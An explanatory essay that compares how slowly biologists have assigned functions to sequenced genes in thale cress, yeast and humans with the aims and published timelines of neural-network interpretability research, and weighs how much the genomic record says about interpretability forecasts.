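# From Genome Sequence to Gene Function: What the Slow Path Implies for Interpretability Timelines

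## Why compare a sequenced genome with a trained neural network?

Functional genomics is the genome-wide study of what genes and other DNA elements do. Mechanistic interpretability ("interpretability" for short) is the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal parts and their interactions. Biologists finished reading the human genome to a high standard in April 2003, but more than twenty years later they have still recorded no role for a sizeable share of its genes. Engineers can likewise read every number in a language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, without knowing what most of its parts do. Some interpretability researchers have published dates by which they expect to know. Biologists made comparable predictions around the time of the Human Genome Project, and enough time has passed to check them.

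### Genes and the records biologists keep of them

A genome is an organism's complete set of DNA. DNA is a long molecule built from four chemical units, or bases, written A, C, G and T. The human genome has about 3 billion pairs of bases, according to the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI). A gene, in the traditional sense, is a stretch of DNA with the instructions for making a particular protein or set of proteins. The cell copies the gene into a messenger molecule, and a molecular machine reads the copy and links amino acids in the order the copy specifies. The resulting proteins form body structures, control chemical reactions and carry signals between cells. A change in a single gene can cause sickle cell anaemia.

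Some DNA matters even though it doesn't code for any protein. Regulatory elements, for example, are stretches of DNA that affect when, where or how strongly a cell uses a gene. One kind, the promoter, marks where the copying of a gene begins. Many promoters contain a short sequence that starts with the letters TATA, and biologists scan genomes for this "TATA box" to find promoters. Guttinger and Love point out in *modENCODE and the Elaboration of Functional Genomic Methodology* that the sequence only indicates where a promoter could be, and that the search makes errors.

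Biologists record what they learn about a gene as annotations, which state what a part is or does and give the evidence for it. Most annotations of gene function use the Gene Ontology (GO), a shared vocabulary with terms for a gene product's molecular activity, the biological process it serves and its location in the cell. For example, *A compendium of human gene functions derived from evolutionary modelling* (Feuermann, Mi and colleagues, 2025) gives the human gene *ATG7* the term "Atg8 activating enzyme activity", which means that its protein activates one of a family of small tags that cells attach to other molecules. The supporting experiments used mice and budding yeast. The modellers extend the yeast result to humans through homology, or descent from a common ancestor. They infer that an ancient *ATG7*-like gene already had the activity and that the human gene inherited it.

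### Weights, neurons, features and circuits

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations that turns an input, such as text encoded as numbers, into an output. Its weights are the numbers that set how strongly one step affects the next, and training adjusts them gradually to improve the outputs. A neuron is a single computing unit in the chain. Its value for a given input is called its activation, and researchers say it "fires" when that value is high. In early image-recognition networks, they found neurons that fired in response to cars and others that fired in response to wheels.

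The car neuron fired partly because wheel neurons had fired for the lower part of the image. A set of connected parts that together carry out a step of computation is called a circuit. *The Urgency of Interpretability*, a 2025 essay by Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives an example from a language model. When someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, activity that represents "Dallas" triggers activity that represents "Texas", which combines with "capital" to lead to "Austin".

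Many neurons seemed hard to describe so neatly. The most famous one, in an image network, responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers therefore turned to features, which are patterns of activity, often spread over many neurons, that they take to stand for one concept each. To find features, they train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the model's activity using a few features from a very long list. Anthropic's researchers used this method to find over 30 million features in one of the company's models. One stood for the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they amplified it, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

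Researchers now dispute whether the detour through features was necessary. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence and that most neurons make sense as they stand. Cammarata now thinks that the cat-and-car neuron responded to a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest summarising *MIT Technology Review*. A separate test in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) also points this way. It examined both what makes neurons fire and what they add to a model's output, and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Interpretability researchers have not settled what the parts are. Geneticists have had a milder form of this trouble.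 Guttinger and Love note that the concept of a gene changed considerably, partly because of what the large genome projects found.

### The parallel, and who has drawn it

The first reason for the comparison is that anyone who has a genome sequence or a file of weights can inspect every letter or number in it. But those letters and numbers do not explain the behaviour of the organism or the network. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* (2023) states that researchers know the mathematics of a trained network exactly, since each neuron performs simple arithmetic, but do not know why those operations produce the behaviour they see.

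Genomes and neural networks also have similar origins, because no person designed their inner workings. Amodei notes that Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic and a pioneer of interpretability, often says generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built". Developers choose the architecture, the data and the training method, but the mechanisms inside emerge on their own. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a paper by Anthropic researchers, compares the difficulties of interpretability to those of biology, which studies the products of billions of years of evolution. In an interview with Quanta Magazine (2025), the researcher Naomi Saphra argues that interpretability researchers need a model's training history, just as biologists need an organism's evolutionary history, because some structures that look important may be vestigial.

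Biologists have drawn the connection too. *Circuit design in biology and machine learning*, a 2025 paper in the journal *Evolution*, treats natural selection as a trial-and-error learning process and examines what biologists can learn from machine learning about the biochemical and neural circuits that selection produced.

The comparison with the Human Genome Project came up in a 2025 Sequoia Capital podcast, *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*. Eric Ho, Goodfire's chief executive, had just described a future in which developers shape a network deliberately, as one shapes a bonsai tree. Roelof Botha, an investor at Sequoia with some background in genetics, said this sounded like a parallel to the genome project, in which scientists first read the DNA, then understand the building blocks of life, then edit them with tools such as CRISPR. Ho agreed and said, "We think about that analogy a lot."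 Goodfire has also used sparse autoencoders to study Evo 2, a network trained on DNA sequences. Neither speaker mentioned how long Botha's middle step had taken or that it was unfinished, which is what matters for anyone using the genome as a guide to timing.

### Five stages from reading to use

"Understanding" a genome or a network covers several achievements that can arrive decades apart. It helps to separate them:

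1. Reading: obtaining a complete and accurate record of the raw parts.
2. Listing: dividing that record into units worth asking about, such as genes or features.
3. Assigning roles: stating what each unit does, with evidence.
4. Predicting: saying in advance what a change to a unit will do to the whole.
5. Relying: using the knowledge where a mistake has a cost, as in a diagnosis or a safety check.

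Very roughly, genomics is well into the third stage for protein-coding genes and less far along for the rest of the genome. Its achievements in prediction and practical use are real but uneven. Interpretability researchers needed no work to complete the first stage, still disagree about the second, and have begun the third, and their methods already have some practical uses.

An international project took from 1990 to 2003 to sequence the human genome. Researchers can read a trained neural network immediately because training leaves an exact copy of every weight. Ho considers this a huge advantage over neuroscience, where getting any signal from a single cell can take a long time.

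Listing the components is harder than it sounds in both fields. Guttinger and Love observe that a genome does not divide into components the way a bicycle does. Biologists also do not know whether they have identified every type of element. Amodei suspects that even a small language model may hold a billion or more concepts, in which case the 30 million features that Anthropic found were a small fraction of them. But if Cammarata is right about neurons, much of the listing is already done, since anyone can count them.

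*The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* reports that 82% of human protein-coding genes have reviewed GO annotations, which assign roles to genes, and that 68% have annotations based on experimental evidence. A gene counts once it has a reviewed annotation, which may fall well short of a full account of what it does, and biologists also disagree about what "function" should mean. Estimates for neural networks vary much more. Cammarata's preliminary audit of one open model estimated that roughly 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. According to *Media Monitor*, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. The two figures do not strictly contradict each other, because Cammarata asks whether a neuron has a main job that someone can name, while Hilton's figure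 concerns the workings as a whole. A neuron with a clear label can take part in many computations that nobody has traced. Amodei expects a model to contain millions of circuits, of which researchers had found only a small number by hand.

The stages need not come in order. *Position* (2026), a paper on evaluating interpretability methods in genomics, describes neural networks trained on laboratory data that can predict from a DNA sequence how active a gene will be or where regulatory proteins will bind. Biologists have therefore reached some of the fourth stage, prediction, without the third, but they now have a second opaque system to understand, the network itself. Geneticists study what these networks have learned with interpretability methods such as sparse autoencoders. On the network side, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that neurons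 are "predictable units of computation", a result that concerns when a neuron will fire. Predicting all the effects of altering a neuron is a further step, and Ho conceded in 2025 that Goodfire had not yet managed precise edits without side effects.

People have begun to rely on results from both fields in practice. Genetic screening and diagnostic tests are in use, although NHGRI estimated in 2022 that most new drugs from genome-based research were at least 10 to 15 years away. For neural networks, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained for the purpose. The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic are deliberately pursuing this fifth stage without having finished the third. *A Pragmatic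 Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced Google DeepMind's turn from ambitious reverse engineering to problems of direct practical use. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, from seeking a full understanding of mechanisms to work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

### Goals, forecasts and what one case can show

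Statements about the future of a science include goals (what people work towards), forecasts (what someone expects) and extrapolations (a trend carried forward), and people often quote one kind as if it were another. All three appear close together in Amodei's essay. Anthropic's aim of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027 is a goal. Amodei's strong bet on a mature "MRI for AI" within 5 to 10 years is a forecast, which he ties to an extrapolation with the phrase "on its current trajectory".

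Goals, forecasts and extrapolations need to be judged differently. A team that misses a goal didn't necessarily believe anything false, because teams often set targets they expect to miss. A forecast turns out right or wrong when its date arrives, but if it gave a probability, judging it fairly requires many such forecasts from the same person. An extrapolation can fail because the trend changes or because the data points never measured the same thing.

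Gene annotation shows how easily the last problem arises. Feuermann and colleagues recount that two analyses of the draft genome in 2001 reported a known or predictable function for about 40% and 58% of human protein-coding genes. Their own figure for 2025 is about 82%. A straight line from 58% rises by one percentage point a year and reaches 100% in 2043, while a line from 40% rises by 1.75 points a year and reaches 100% in 2035. Neither date is trustworthy, because the 2001 analyses put most genes into a single broad category with no traceable evidence, so the early and late figures count different things. The remaining genes may well also be harder than those already annotated.

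A single precedent, however well documented, should also move an estimate only a little. Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough sense of how much. Suppose someone has no idea how often scientists who can read all the parts of a system still need decades to explain them, and so starts at one half. After *s* slow cases out of *n*, the rule gives a probability of (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2) that the next will be slow, so one slow case out of one raises the estimate to two thirds. The genome should raise it by less than that, because the rule treats the cases as random draws from one pool, and people chose this comparison already knowing how it had turned out.

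A single case is more useful for refuting a general claim, such as the claim that complete access to the parts soon brings understanding, and it can suggest specific causes of delay to look for elsewhere. Guttinger and Love explain that deleting a stretch of DNA may reveal nothing about its role, because living systems often contain redundant elements that compensate for the loss. Something similar happens in neural networks. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. They also found that these neurons generally represented related concepts, so redundancy may be a less serious obstacle in networks. Comparing specific causes of delay in this way is more informative about timing than the number of years genomics has taken.

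Other precedents suggest different expectations. Ho also mentioned the steam engine, which worked, though it sometimes exploded, before anyone understood thermodynamics. Olah's 2022 note, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares interpreting a neural network to reverse engineering a compiled computer program. That comparison is more hopeful, since engineers can often work out even very large programs eventually, but unlike the genome or a network's weights, those programs were written by people. In neuroscience, Mineault's *The Future of the Brain, past and present* (2026) revisited a collection of forecasts from 2014 and concluded that new tools had delivered, that turning findings into treatments had stayed hard, and that "we are very bad at predicting exponential technology". That last conclusion makes it harder to forecast interpretability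 from the genome, because interpretability researchers already use language models to label the parts of other models, and the labels should improve as the models do.

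## What did biologists forecast about gene function, and what happened?

Biologists have more than once named a year by which they would know what every gene in a species does. Plant researchers chose 2010 for thale cress. Yeast geneticists chose 2007 for baker's yeast, and then about 2020. The US genome institute suggested 2030 for humans. The plant and yeast dates have passed with hundreds or thousands of genes still unexplained, and the human date will probably pass the same way. Predictions about reading DNA did much better over the same years.

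How far each forecast missed its date depends on what counts as knowing a gene's function. Some of these biologists never stated a criterion. When others did, the people who later counted the results often used a different one.

### Thale cress by 2010

Plant biologists study thale cress (*Arabidopsis thaliana*), a small relative of cabbage with no commercial value, because it grows quickly, takes up little room and has a small genome. In 1990 a committee of nine scientists planned to have its genome sequenced by the end of the century, and an international team published the sequence in December 2000. That year plant biologists also proposed to determine the function of every gene by 2010, and the US National Science Foundation based a funding programme on the proposal.

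The Multinational Arabidopsis Steering Committee's *Multinational Coordinated Arabidopsis thaliana Functional Genomics Project* (2002) states the goal of finding the function of each of about 25,500 genes "in its cellular, organismal, and evolutionary context". Read literally, that means knowing what each gene's product does in the cell, what it contributes to the whole plant and how that role evolved. The committee's "ultimate goal" was to understand the biology of a flowering plant completely, which it expected would let biologists predict the results of experiments.

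The committee recognized that much of the work remained after sequencing. It compared the sequence to a painter's charcoal sketch, an outline that "provides data, but little understanding". Its confidence probably came more from the project's record over the previous decade. The 2002 plan lists the goals of 1990 beside the progress made by 2000, and the committee judged that the project had accomplished or surpassed all of them. Tools that nobody had planned for had also arrived, such as DNA chips, which measure the activity of many genes at once. Such a record is a good reason to trust the same people's next target date if the next task is similar to the last.

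In August 2005 plant biologists met in Arlington, Virginia, to assess their progress. They reported in the North American Arabidopsis Steering Committee's *Mid-course Assessment of the Arabidopsis 2010 Project* (2005) that the programme, which had funded 86 projects so far, had met or surpassed most of its goals for the first five years. The achievements they singled out were mainly tools, such as large collections of plants in which a piece of foreign DNA interrupts a known gene. About 92% of genes had such an insertion, and about 70% had one in a place likely to disable the gene. Any laboratory could order the seeds. Bevan and Walsh (2005) reviewed the same five years in *The Arabidopsis genome* and concluded that plant scientists now had many of the resources they needed to describe every gene's function by 2010. But to learn what a disabled gene does, researchers still have to grow the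 plant, notice what has changed and work out why.

The Arlington participants also saw that the goal needed a finishing line. Their first recommendation was to define benchmarks for gene function and apply them across the whole genome. By the end of the project, they wrote, it should be possible to define each gene by three kinds of data:

- its expression pattern, meaning when and where the plant uses the gene, and under what conditions;
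- the proteins with which its own protein interacts;
- the regulatory elements that control it.

This was a much easier target than the 2002 one. Laboratories can collect all three kinds of data for thousands of genes at a time without working out what any particular gene contributes to the plant. The data are clues to function, and the participants described them that way, but a gene's function can still be unknown after all three have been collected. *Hidden in plain sight* (Wood, Lock and colleagues, 2019) gives an example. Knowing that a protein is a kinase, a type of enzyme, tells a biologist rather little. It becomes informative when the biologist also finds that a cell without the gene fails at a particular stage of cell division and that the protein sits on the chromosomes.

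The participants had reasons for the change other than convenience. They meant the benchmarks as a "base level description" and expected detailed work on many genes to continue alongside. They had also learned that one gene may have several functions and that many genes work jointly, so "the function of every gene" was a less clearly defined goal than it had seemed in 2000. Still, they could have met all three benchmarks for every gene by 2010 and announced success without having done what the 2002 plan described.

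Later counts used GO terms instead, and by that measure the project fell well short. *RARGE II* (Akiyama, Kurotani et al., 2013) reported that only 40% of the plant's genes had at least one GO annotation based on an experiment. *The Arabidopsis Information Resource in 2024* (Reiser, Bakker et al., 2024) found that 74% of the plant's proteins had at least one GO term and that half of those, or 37% of all the proteins, had experimental support. The two teams may not have used the same gene list or the same rules, so the small drop means little, but the figures provide no evidence that the experimentally supported share grew between the two papers.

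Even the 74% figure overstates what is known, because it includes genes for which the only thing recorded is where in the cell the protein sits, which software can often predict. *Plant genome and transcriptome annotations*, a 2017 analysis, excluded location and found that 64% of the genes had a term for either a molecular activity or a biological process. By a stricter standard, *PlantConnectome*, a 2025 paper on a database of plant research, reports that experiments have comprehensively characterised only about 15% of the genes. It also reports that the yearly number of new GO terms for the plant peaked at about 1,200 in 2008, two years before the deadline, and had fallen to about 380 by 2023. *EARLY ABORTION 1 is an evolutionarily conserved gene required for plant reproduction*, a 2026 paper, describes a search for neglected genes that began with a list of 6,838 whose molecular function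 and biological process were both recorded as unknown.

A coverage percentage means little without its criterion, as a count from 2005 shows. Bevan and Walsh mention that a team revising the genome's annotation had assigned every protein to at least one GO category by hand. On that basis coverage fell from 100% in 2005 to 74% in 2024, but the drop doesn't reflect lost knowledge. The team explained in *Complete reannotation of the Arabidopsis genome* that most of its GO terms were based on similarity to proteins already studied elsewhere, since no experiments on the plant's own genes were available. Some entries may also have been placeholders, because annotators can assign a gene to the broadest term in a category to record that they looked and found nothing.

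### Baker's yeast by 2007, then by 2020

Baker's yeast, *Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, was the best candidate for an early, complete list of gene functions. It is a single cell with about 6,000 genes, it doubles in under two hours, and geneticists can disable its genes easily. In 1996 it became the first organism with a cell nucleus to have its whole genome sequenced. By 2007 there were more yeast researchers than yeast genes (Peña-Castillo and Hughes, 2007, *Why are there still over 1,000 uncharacterized yeast genes?*).

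Yeast geneticists were too optimistic even before they had the sequence. Wood and colleagues recall that researchers generally assumed few yeast proteins remained to be discovered. When a consortium sequenced the first chromosome in 1992, previously undetected genes outnumbered the mapped ones by five to one. The full sequence confirmed that there was no indication of what more than half of all the genes did.

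Progress was then so rapid that one geneticist projected when it would be complete. Maher, in *Yeast*, an article in the magazine *The Scientist*, describes a conference talk by Mark Johnston, then president of the Genetics Society of America. Johnston had found that the number of "known" genes in the Yeast Proteome Database had risen in a remarkably straight line to 4,679. If the line continued, biologists would know all 6,000 by 1 April 2007, "give or take 8.37 days". The date and the absurd precision show that Johnston was at least half joking, and Maher noted that a "known" gene could still be pretty mysterious. Wood and colleagues report that Timothy Hughes, a geneticist at the University of Toronto, and others pointed out in 2004 that the same database listed 80% of yeast genes as known, while stricter criteria based on GO left 30–40% unknown.

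On 20 March 2007, twelve days before the forecast date for solving the yeast genome, Peña-Castillo and Hughes downloaded the list of uncharacterised genes from the *Saccharomyces* Genome Database, the main public record for yeast, and analysed 1,253 of them. Biologists could have seen the great majority of these genes in the original sequence, so most were not late discoveries. About half of the 1,253 encoded a protein with a recognisable segment that might hint at its activity.

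Peña-Castillo and Hughes then extrapolated from their data that an almost complete list of yeast gene functions should exist by about 2020, according to *Did the early full genome sequencing of yeast boost gene function discovery?* (Tantoso, Eisenhaber and colleagues, 2023). This forecast is the cleanest test in the record because they were explaining a disappointment, which gave them no obvious reason to flatter the field, and because they used a public database that anyone could consult later.

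To clear 1,253 genes between 2007 and 2020, biologists would have had to characterise about 96 a year, which would have left roughly 350 by August 2016. *Saccharomyces cerevisiae metabolism in ecological context* recorded 669 at that date, so the real pace had been about 62 a year. At that pace, biologists would have finished in the late 2020s. But in 2023 *Global analysis of the yeast knockout phenome* put the same class at 688. Biologists had cleared a little under half of the backlog in sixteen years, and had apparently made all of that progress in the first nine.

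Tantoso and colleagues tested the forecast with a different count. In June 2023, the database still described 932 yeast reading frames (stretches of DNA that could code for a protein) as making a "protein with unknown function". That is over 200 more than the other count from the same database that year, which covers only genes that probably make a protein not yet confirmed in yeast. The larger count also includes confirmed proteins whose function biologists don't know. It therefore better measures what remains unknown, but comparing it with the 1,253 of 2007 would mix two definitions. The forecast failed by either count. Progress has not surged since then. *Yeast gene of unknown function YGL081W is involved in DNA damage response* gave the total as nearly 950 in 2025.

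Wood and colleagues reached a similar result with another method. They counted a protein as known if it had at least one GO term for an informative biological process, excluding vague terms such as "metabolism". By this test, 978 baker's yeast proteins were still unknown in 2018. The known share had risen from 77% to 82% in about ten years. In fission yeast, a distant relative that geneticists also study closely, it had risen from 80% to 84%.

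Tantoso and colleagues replaced the failed date with a new one, about fifty years away, based on publication counts. They counted each scientific article as one unit and divided it among the genes it mentioned, in proportion to how often it mentioned each. By 2023, 640 of the 6,691 protein-coding genes had never been discussed in the literature. About 30 genes a year were being mentioned for the first time, down from about 300 a year in the late 1990s, so it would take more than 20 years for the rest to be mentioned. Almost 4,000 genes had fewer than five units, and about 70 a year were reaching five, so it would take about 55 years for all of them to get there. About 4,800 had fewer than ten, and about 100 a year were reaching ten, which would take about 50 years.

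The last two estimates can't both be right, because a gene must collect five units before it can collect ten, so the genes can't all reach ten units sooner than they all reach five. The estimates assume that today's rates will hold, but a hundred genes a year can pass ten units only while there are enough genes between five and ten. There were 959 such genes in 2023, and that supply would run down within a few decades. The fifty-year figure also concerns a harder question than the one asked in 2007. Roughly 70% of yeast genes fall short of ten units, whereas only 18% of the proteins failed the test that Wood and colleagues applied. Publications measure attention, and biologists can know what a gene does without having written much about it, for instance from its relatives in other species. The estimate is best read as a sign that nobody who looks at the recent trend expects completion soon.

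### Human genes by 2030

In October 2020 NHGRI, the US genome institute, published its plan for the next decade, *Strategic vision for improving human health at The Forefront of Genomics* (Green, Gunter and colleagues, 2020). The plan ended with ten "bold predictions" for 2030. The second was that "the biological function(s) of every human gene will be known". For the parts of the genome that do not code for proteins, such knowledge would be "the rule rather than the exception".

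They introduced the list by saying that the ten predictions "might come true" but that "most are unlikely to be fully attained". They meant the predictions to inspire people and provoke discussion about what might be possible. Journalists and critics can easily repeat a prediction without the caveat, which makes it look like a plain forecast by a government agency.

Green and colleagues did not define "known", but they wrote that the work must start with establishing the function of each human gene, including the effects of knocking it out. This suggests a standard closer to the 2002 one for thale cress than to a single GO term. They also listed finding the role of "the vast majority of functional elements" in the genome among the major unsolved problems. For the second prediction to come true, biologists would therefore have to learn what most of these elements do within ten years.

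The prediction isn't due yet, but it looks unlikely to come true. Wood and colleagues found that 3,117 human proteins, about 16% of the total, had no informative biological process on record in 2018. Biologists would have to explain about 260 a year to bring that to zero by 2030. The Gene Ontology project's figure for 2026 is 82%, which leaves almost a fifth of the genes to explain in about three years. The two counts use different tests, so the higher unexplained share in 2026 doesn't mean that knowledge has shrunk.

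Some of the remaining work may be clerical. Wood and colleagues manually reviewed the human proteins that had no biological process on record and found that they could classify 266 of them as known, from published experiments or from related genes. Nobody had entered this knowledge in the database. Reading the existing literature more thoroughly could therefore raise the percentage quickly without any new discovery, but it would not help with the 3,117 proteins that remained after Wood and colleagues' review.

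Sandwalk's *Bold predictions for human genomics by 2030* (2021), a blog post by a writer working on a book about the human genome, dismissed most of the ten predictions as "bovine manure." It sarcastically predicted that in 2030 there will still be scientists who believe that most of the genome is functional and that genomics will solve all problems by 2040. Disagreement over how much of the genome is functional makes the second of the ten predictions hard to score. If most non-coding DNA does nothing, there are far fewer functions left to find, so the same state of knowledge in 2030 could count as a near success or a clear failure depending on how much of that DNA is functional.

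### Reading DNA and using it in medicine

Over the same period, biologists met or beat their targets for reading DNA. The thale cress sequence arrived in December 2000, as the 1990 plan required, and the Human Genome Project finished early, in 2003. That year, Francis Collins and three colleagues set out NHGRI's priorities for the period after the project and called for a $1,000 human genome sequence. In 2020, Green and colleagues counted that call among the field's model successes. They reported that the cost of sequencing had fallen more than a million-fold and that laboratories had sequenced hundreds of thousands of human genomes. They wrote that the scope and pace of these advances "were nearly unimaginable" when the Human Genome Project began.

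Some of this success also depended on a lenient definition of a complete genome. In 2005, Bevan and Walsh put the analysed part of the thale cress genome at about 119 million of an estimated 146 million bases, so the genome that biologists had called complete in 2000 was still missing nearly a fifth of its length. Most of the missing part lay in repetitive regions around the middle of each chromosome, which were hard to sequence. A team produced the first gapless sequence of a human chromosome, the X, only in 2020, so the announcements of 2000 and 2003 came before the sequences were fully complete.

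Biologists could measure how much sequencing remained. They knew roughly how many bases they lacked and where those bases were, and another laboratory could check the estimate. Yeast geneticists lack the functions of 932 genes, but they don't know whether each one needs a week's work or a new method, and they may disagree about whether a given answer is good enough. A prediction about cost per genome also uses the same unit every year, while the yeast counts alone have used at least four meanings of "known".

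Medicine falls between these cases. Green and colleagues credit the decade before 2020 with "the initial realization of genomic medicine". Doctors use the genomes of tumours to choose targeted drugs, screen for some conditions before birth with a blood sample from the mother, and diagnose rare disorders in children. Researchers have traced the genetic basis of thousands of diseases. The institute proposed steps towards this kind of medicine in 2011, and Green and colleagues count that proposal as a success too, but they are judging their own institute's work, and by a looser standard than a price. They also call the poor uptake of proven genomic methods in clinics a "crucial barrier".

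Several of the 2030 predictions are medical, and they suggest how much remained to be done after three decades of genomics. One is that genomic testing will be as routine as a blood count. Another is that doctors will be able to predict the clinical relevance of every variant they encounter. They would then no longer need the label "variant of uncertain significance", which laboratories use for a DNA difference that they can't call either harmful or harmless. A third is that there will be curative therapies for "dozens of genetic diseases", compared with the thousands whose genetic basis researchers have found. NHGRI estimated in 2022 that most new drugs from genome-based research would arrive after 2030.

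### Is it fair to call a missed goal a failed forecast?

The table sets the dated statements beside their results.

| Statement | Made in | Kind | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence the thale cress genome | 1990 | Goal | 2000 | Met in December 2000, with gaps |
| Sequence a human genome for $1,000 | 2003 | Goal | No date | Green and colleagues count it as a success |
| Determine the function of every thale cress gene | 2000 | Goal | 2010 | Missed; 40% had an experimental GO annotation in 2013 |
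| Define each thale cress gene by expression, interactions and regulatory elements | 2005 | Forecast with a new criterion | 2010 | Later counts used GO terms instead |
| Know all 6,000 yeast genes | Early 2000s | Half-joking extrapolation | 1 April 2007 | Missed; 1,253 uncharacterised in March 2007 |
| Nearly complete the list of yeast gene functions | 2007 | Extrapolation | About 2020 | Missed; 688 uncharacterised, or 932 of unknown function, in 2023 |
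| Complete the list of yeast gene functions | 2023 | Extrapolation | About 2070 to 2080 | Open |
| Know the function of every human gene | 2020 | Aspirational prediction | 2030 | Open; unlikely on present counts |
| Make genomic testing as routine as a blood count | 2020 | Aspirational prediction | 2030 | Open |

The 2030 predictions are the clearest case of targets that people expected to miss. Green and colleagues cautioned that most of their ten predictions would probably not come fully true, so they thought at least six were more likely to fail than succeed. If only two or three have come true in 2030, the list will look embarrassing, but that caution will have been correct. They didn't give each prediction its own probability, so we can't tell how likely they thought the one about gene function was.

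Ambitious goals can be useful even when they prove inaccurate. Green and colleagues argue that bold statements have attracted expertise and brought together funders from different countries. The thale cress programme is decent evidence for this. It missed its goal, but it produced knockout seeds for most of the plant's genes, which biologists still need to find out what those genes do. If its committee had promised only what it was sure of, the programme might have raised less money and built fewer tools.

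The thale cress committee can't use the same defence as Green and colleagues. It presented its 2002 document as an outline of what researchers would need over the next ten years to accomplish the mission. People who write such a plan normally think the goal is within reach, even if they would hesitate to bet on it. By 2005, Bevan and Walsh were already calling the goal a "noteworthy aspiration". If a dated goal becomes an aspiration once the date looks doubtful, it can never be wrong, and it should not have counted as evidence about timing.

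A reasonable way to score a goal is to measure how much of it people had achieved by the deadline, using the criterion they announced at the start. This is hard for thale cress because the committee's criterion of cellular, organismal and evolutionary context was too demanding for anyone to measure progress against. The measurable criteria came later and were easier to meet. Anthropic's goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027 has a similar weakness, because "most" can't be measured until someone lists the problems.

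The yeast extrapolations are the fairest evidence that people misjudged the pace. Peña-Castillo and Hughes had no programme to promote, and Johnston drew his line through real data, whether or not he was joking. Both extrapolations assumed that the remaining genes would be labelled about as fast as the earlier ones, and both gave dates that were too early. Two extrapolations about one organism are a small sample, and these two came from the same circle of researchers and used the same databases, so they don't establish a general rule. Still, they show that a steady trend in the number of labelled genes was a poor guide to when the labelling would end, even in the best-studied organism of its kind.

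## Why did progress slow with many genes still unexplained?

Biologists worked out what yeast genes do quickly for about a decade after sequencing the genome, but progress has been slow since then. In figures that Wood and colleagues assembled, the share of baker's yeast genes with a known function rose from under half in 1996 to 77% by about 2008, but only to 82% over the next ten years. They describe a plateau near 80% across all closely studied species with nucleated cells, including humans.

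In that last decade, the unexplained share of baker's yeast proteins fell from 23% to 18%, or half a percentage point a year. At that rate, biologists would explain the rest in 36 years, by about 2054. This assumes that the last genes will be as easy to explain as the most recent ones. It may be more realistic to assume that biologists explain a fixed proportion of what remains each decade. The drop from 23% to 18% was a reduction of about 22%. If every later decade brought the same proportional cut, about 7% of the proteins would still be unexplained in 2054, and the share wouldn't fall to 1% until the 2130s.

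Newer figures for fission yeast show no recovery. *PomBase in 2026* (Carme, Rutherford and colleagues, 2026), an update on the species' main database, reports that 616 of the 5,058 protein-coding genes had no known role in December 2025. Wood and colleagues had counted 676 in 2018. At that pace of about eight a year, the rest would take more than seventy years. Even this may be too optimistic. The number of genes with a known role rose only from 4,393 in 2018 to 4,395 in 2025, so much of the drop in unknown genes may come from revisions to the gene list or to the set of GO terms that count as a known role.

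Tantoso and colleagues based their fifty-year estimate on publications rather than annotations, dividing each publication among the genes it mentions. They found that the number of genes mentioned for the first time each year began to fall in 1997, the year after the genome sequence came out, and dropped from about 300 to about 30. They conclude that the sequence did not boost the discovery of gene functions.

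Much of that fall would have happened anyway, because each first appearance leaves fewer unmentioned genes. The decline from 1997 to 2021 was close to a straight line, which implies that roughly 4,000 genes first appeared in those years. Since 640 remain, about 4,600 were unmentioned at the start. On these rough figures, an unmentioned gene had a 6% or 7% chance of appearing in an article within a year in the late 1990s, and has just under a 5% chance now. Interest in unmentioned genes has declined, but by much less than the tenfold drop in first appearances.

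### Knockouts that look normal

The standard way to learn what a gene does is to make a knockout, an organism or cell in which that gene is disabled, and look for a change, but often none appears. Wood and colleagues cite an experiment in which only 34% of baker's yeast knockouts grew abnormally under standard laboratory conditions. When the experimenters also tested growth under many chemical and environmental stresses, 97% of the genes were necessary for the best growth in at least one condition.

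Biologists therefore explained the genes with obvious effects first. Among fission yeast genes with a known role, 29% are essential, meaning the cell can't grow without them even in rich food. Wood and colleagues found that only 4% of 410 unexplained genes with relatives in more distant species were essential. Harsher tests help somewhat, since about 26% of all the unexplained fission yeast genes affect growth or survival when the cells are exposed to particular chemicals, compared with under 4% in standard conditions.

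Few conditions reveal the effect of losing a given gene. *Global analysis of the yeast knockout phenome* pools about 14,500 screens of about 5,000 baker's yeast strains, each lacking one gene. Each screen measures one property across the collection, such as growth in the presence of a drug. An effect counts as strong if the strain's measurement is more than three standard deviations from that of the most typical strain. Deleting the median gene has a strong effect in 0.6% of screens.

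Virtually every gene has at least one strong effect, which the paper treats as support for the idea that no gene is truly dispensable. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because chance alone could produce the same result. If the measurements were scattered around the typical value in a bell curve, about 0.3% of them would pass the threshold, and over thousands of screens nearly every gene would pass a few times.

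A real effect may also reveal little about a gene's role. Strains that can't make tryptophan, one of the building blocks of proteins, are sensitive to 1,138 chemical compounds, including an antipsychotic drug and two pesticides. This is probably because many chemicals interfere with the cell's uptake or use of tryptophan, and a strain that can't make its own can't make up the shortfall. A biologist who saw only one of these sensitivities might instead suppose that the missing gene protects the cell against that compound. The 97% figure shows that removing nearly any gene has a detectable effect under some condition, but it doesn't explain why the gene matters under that condition.

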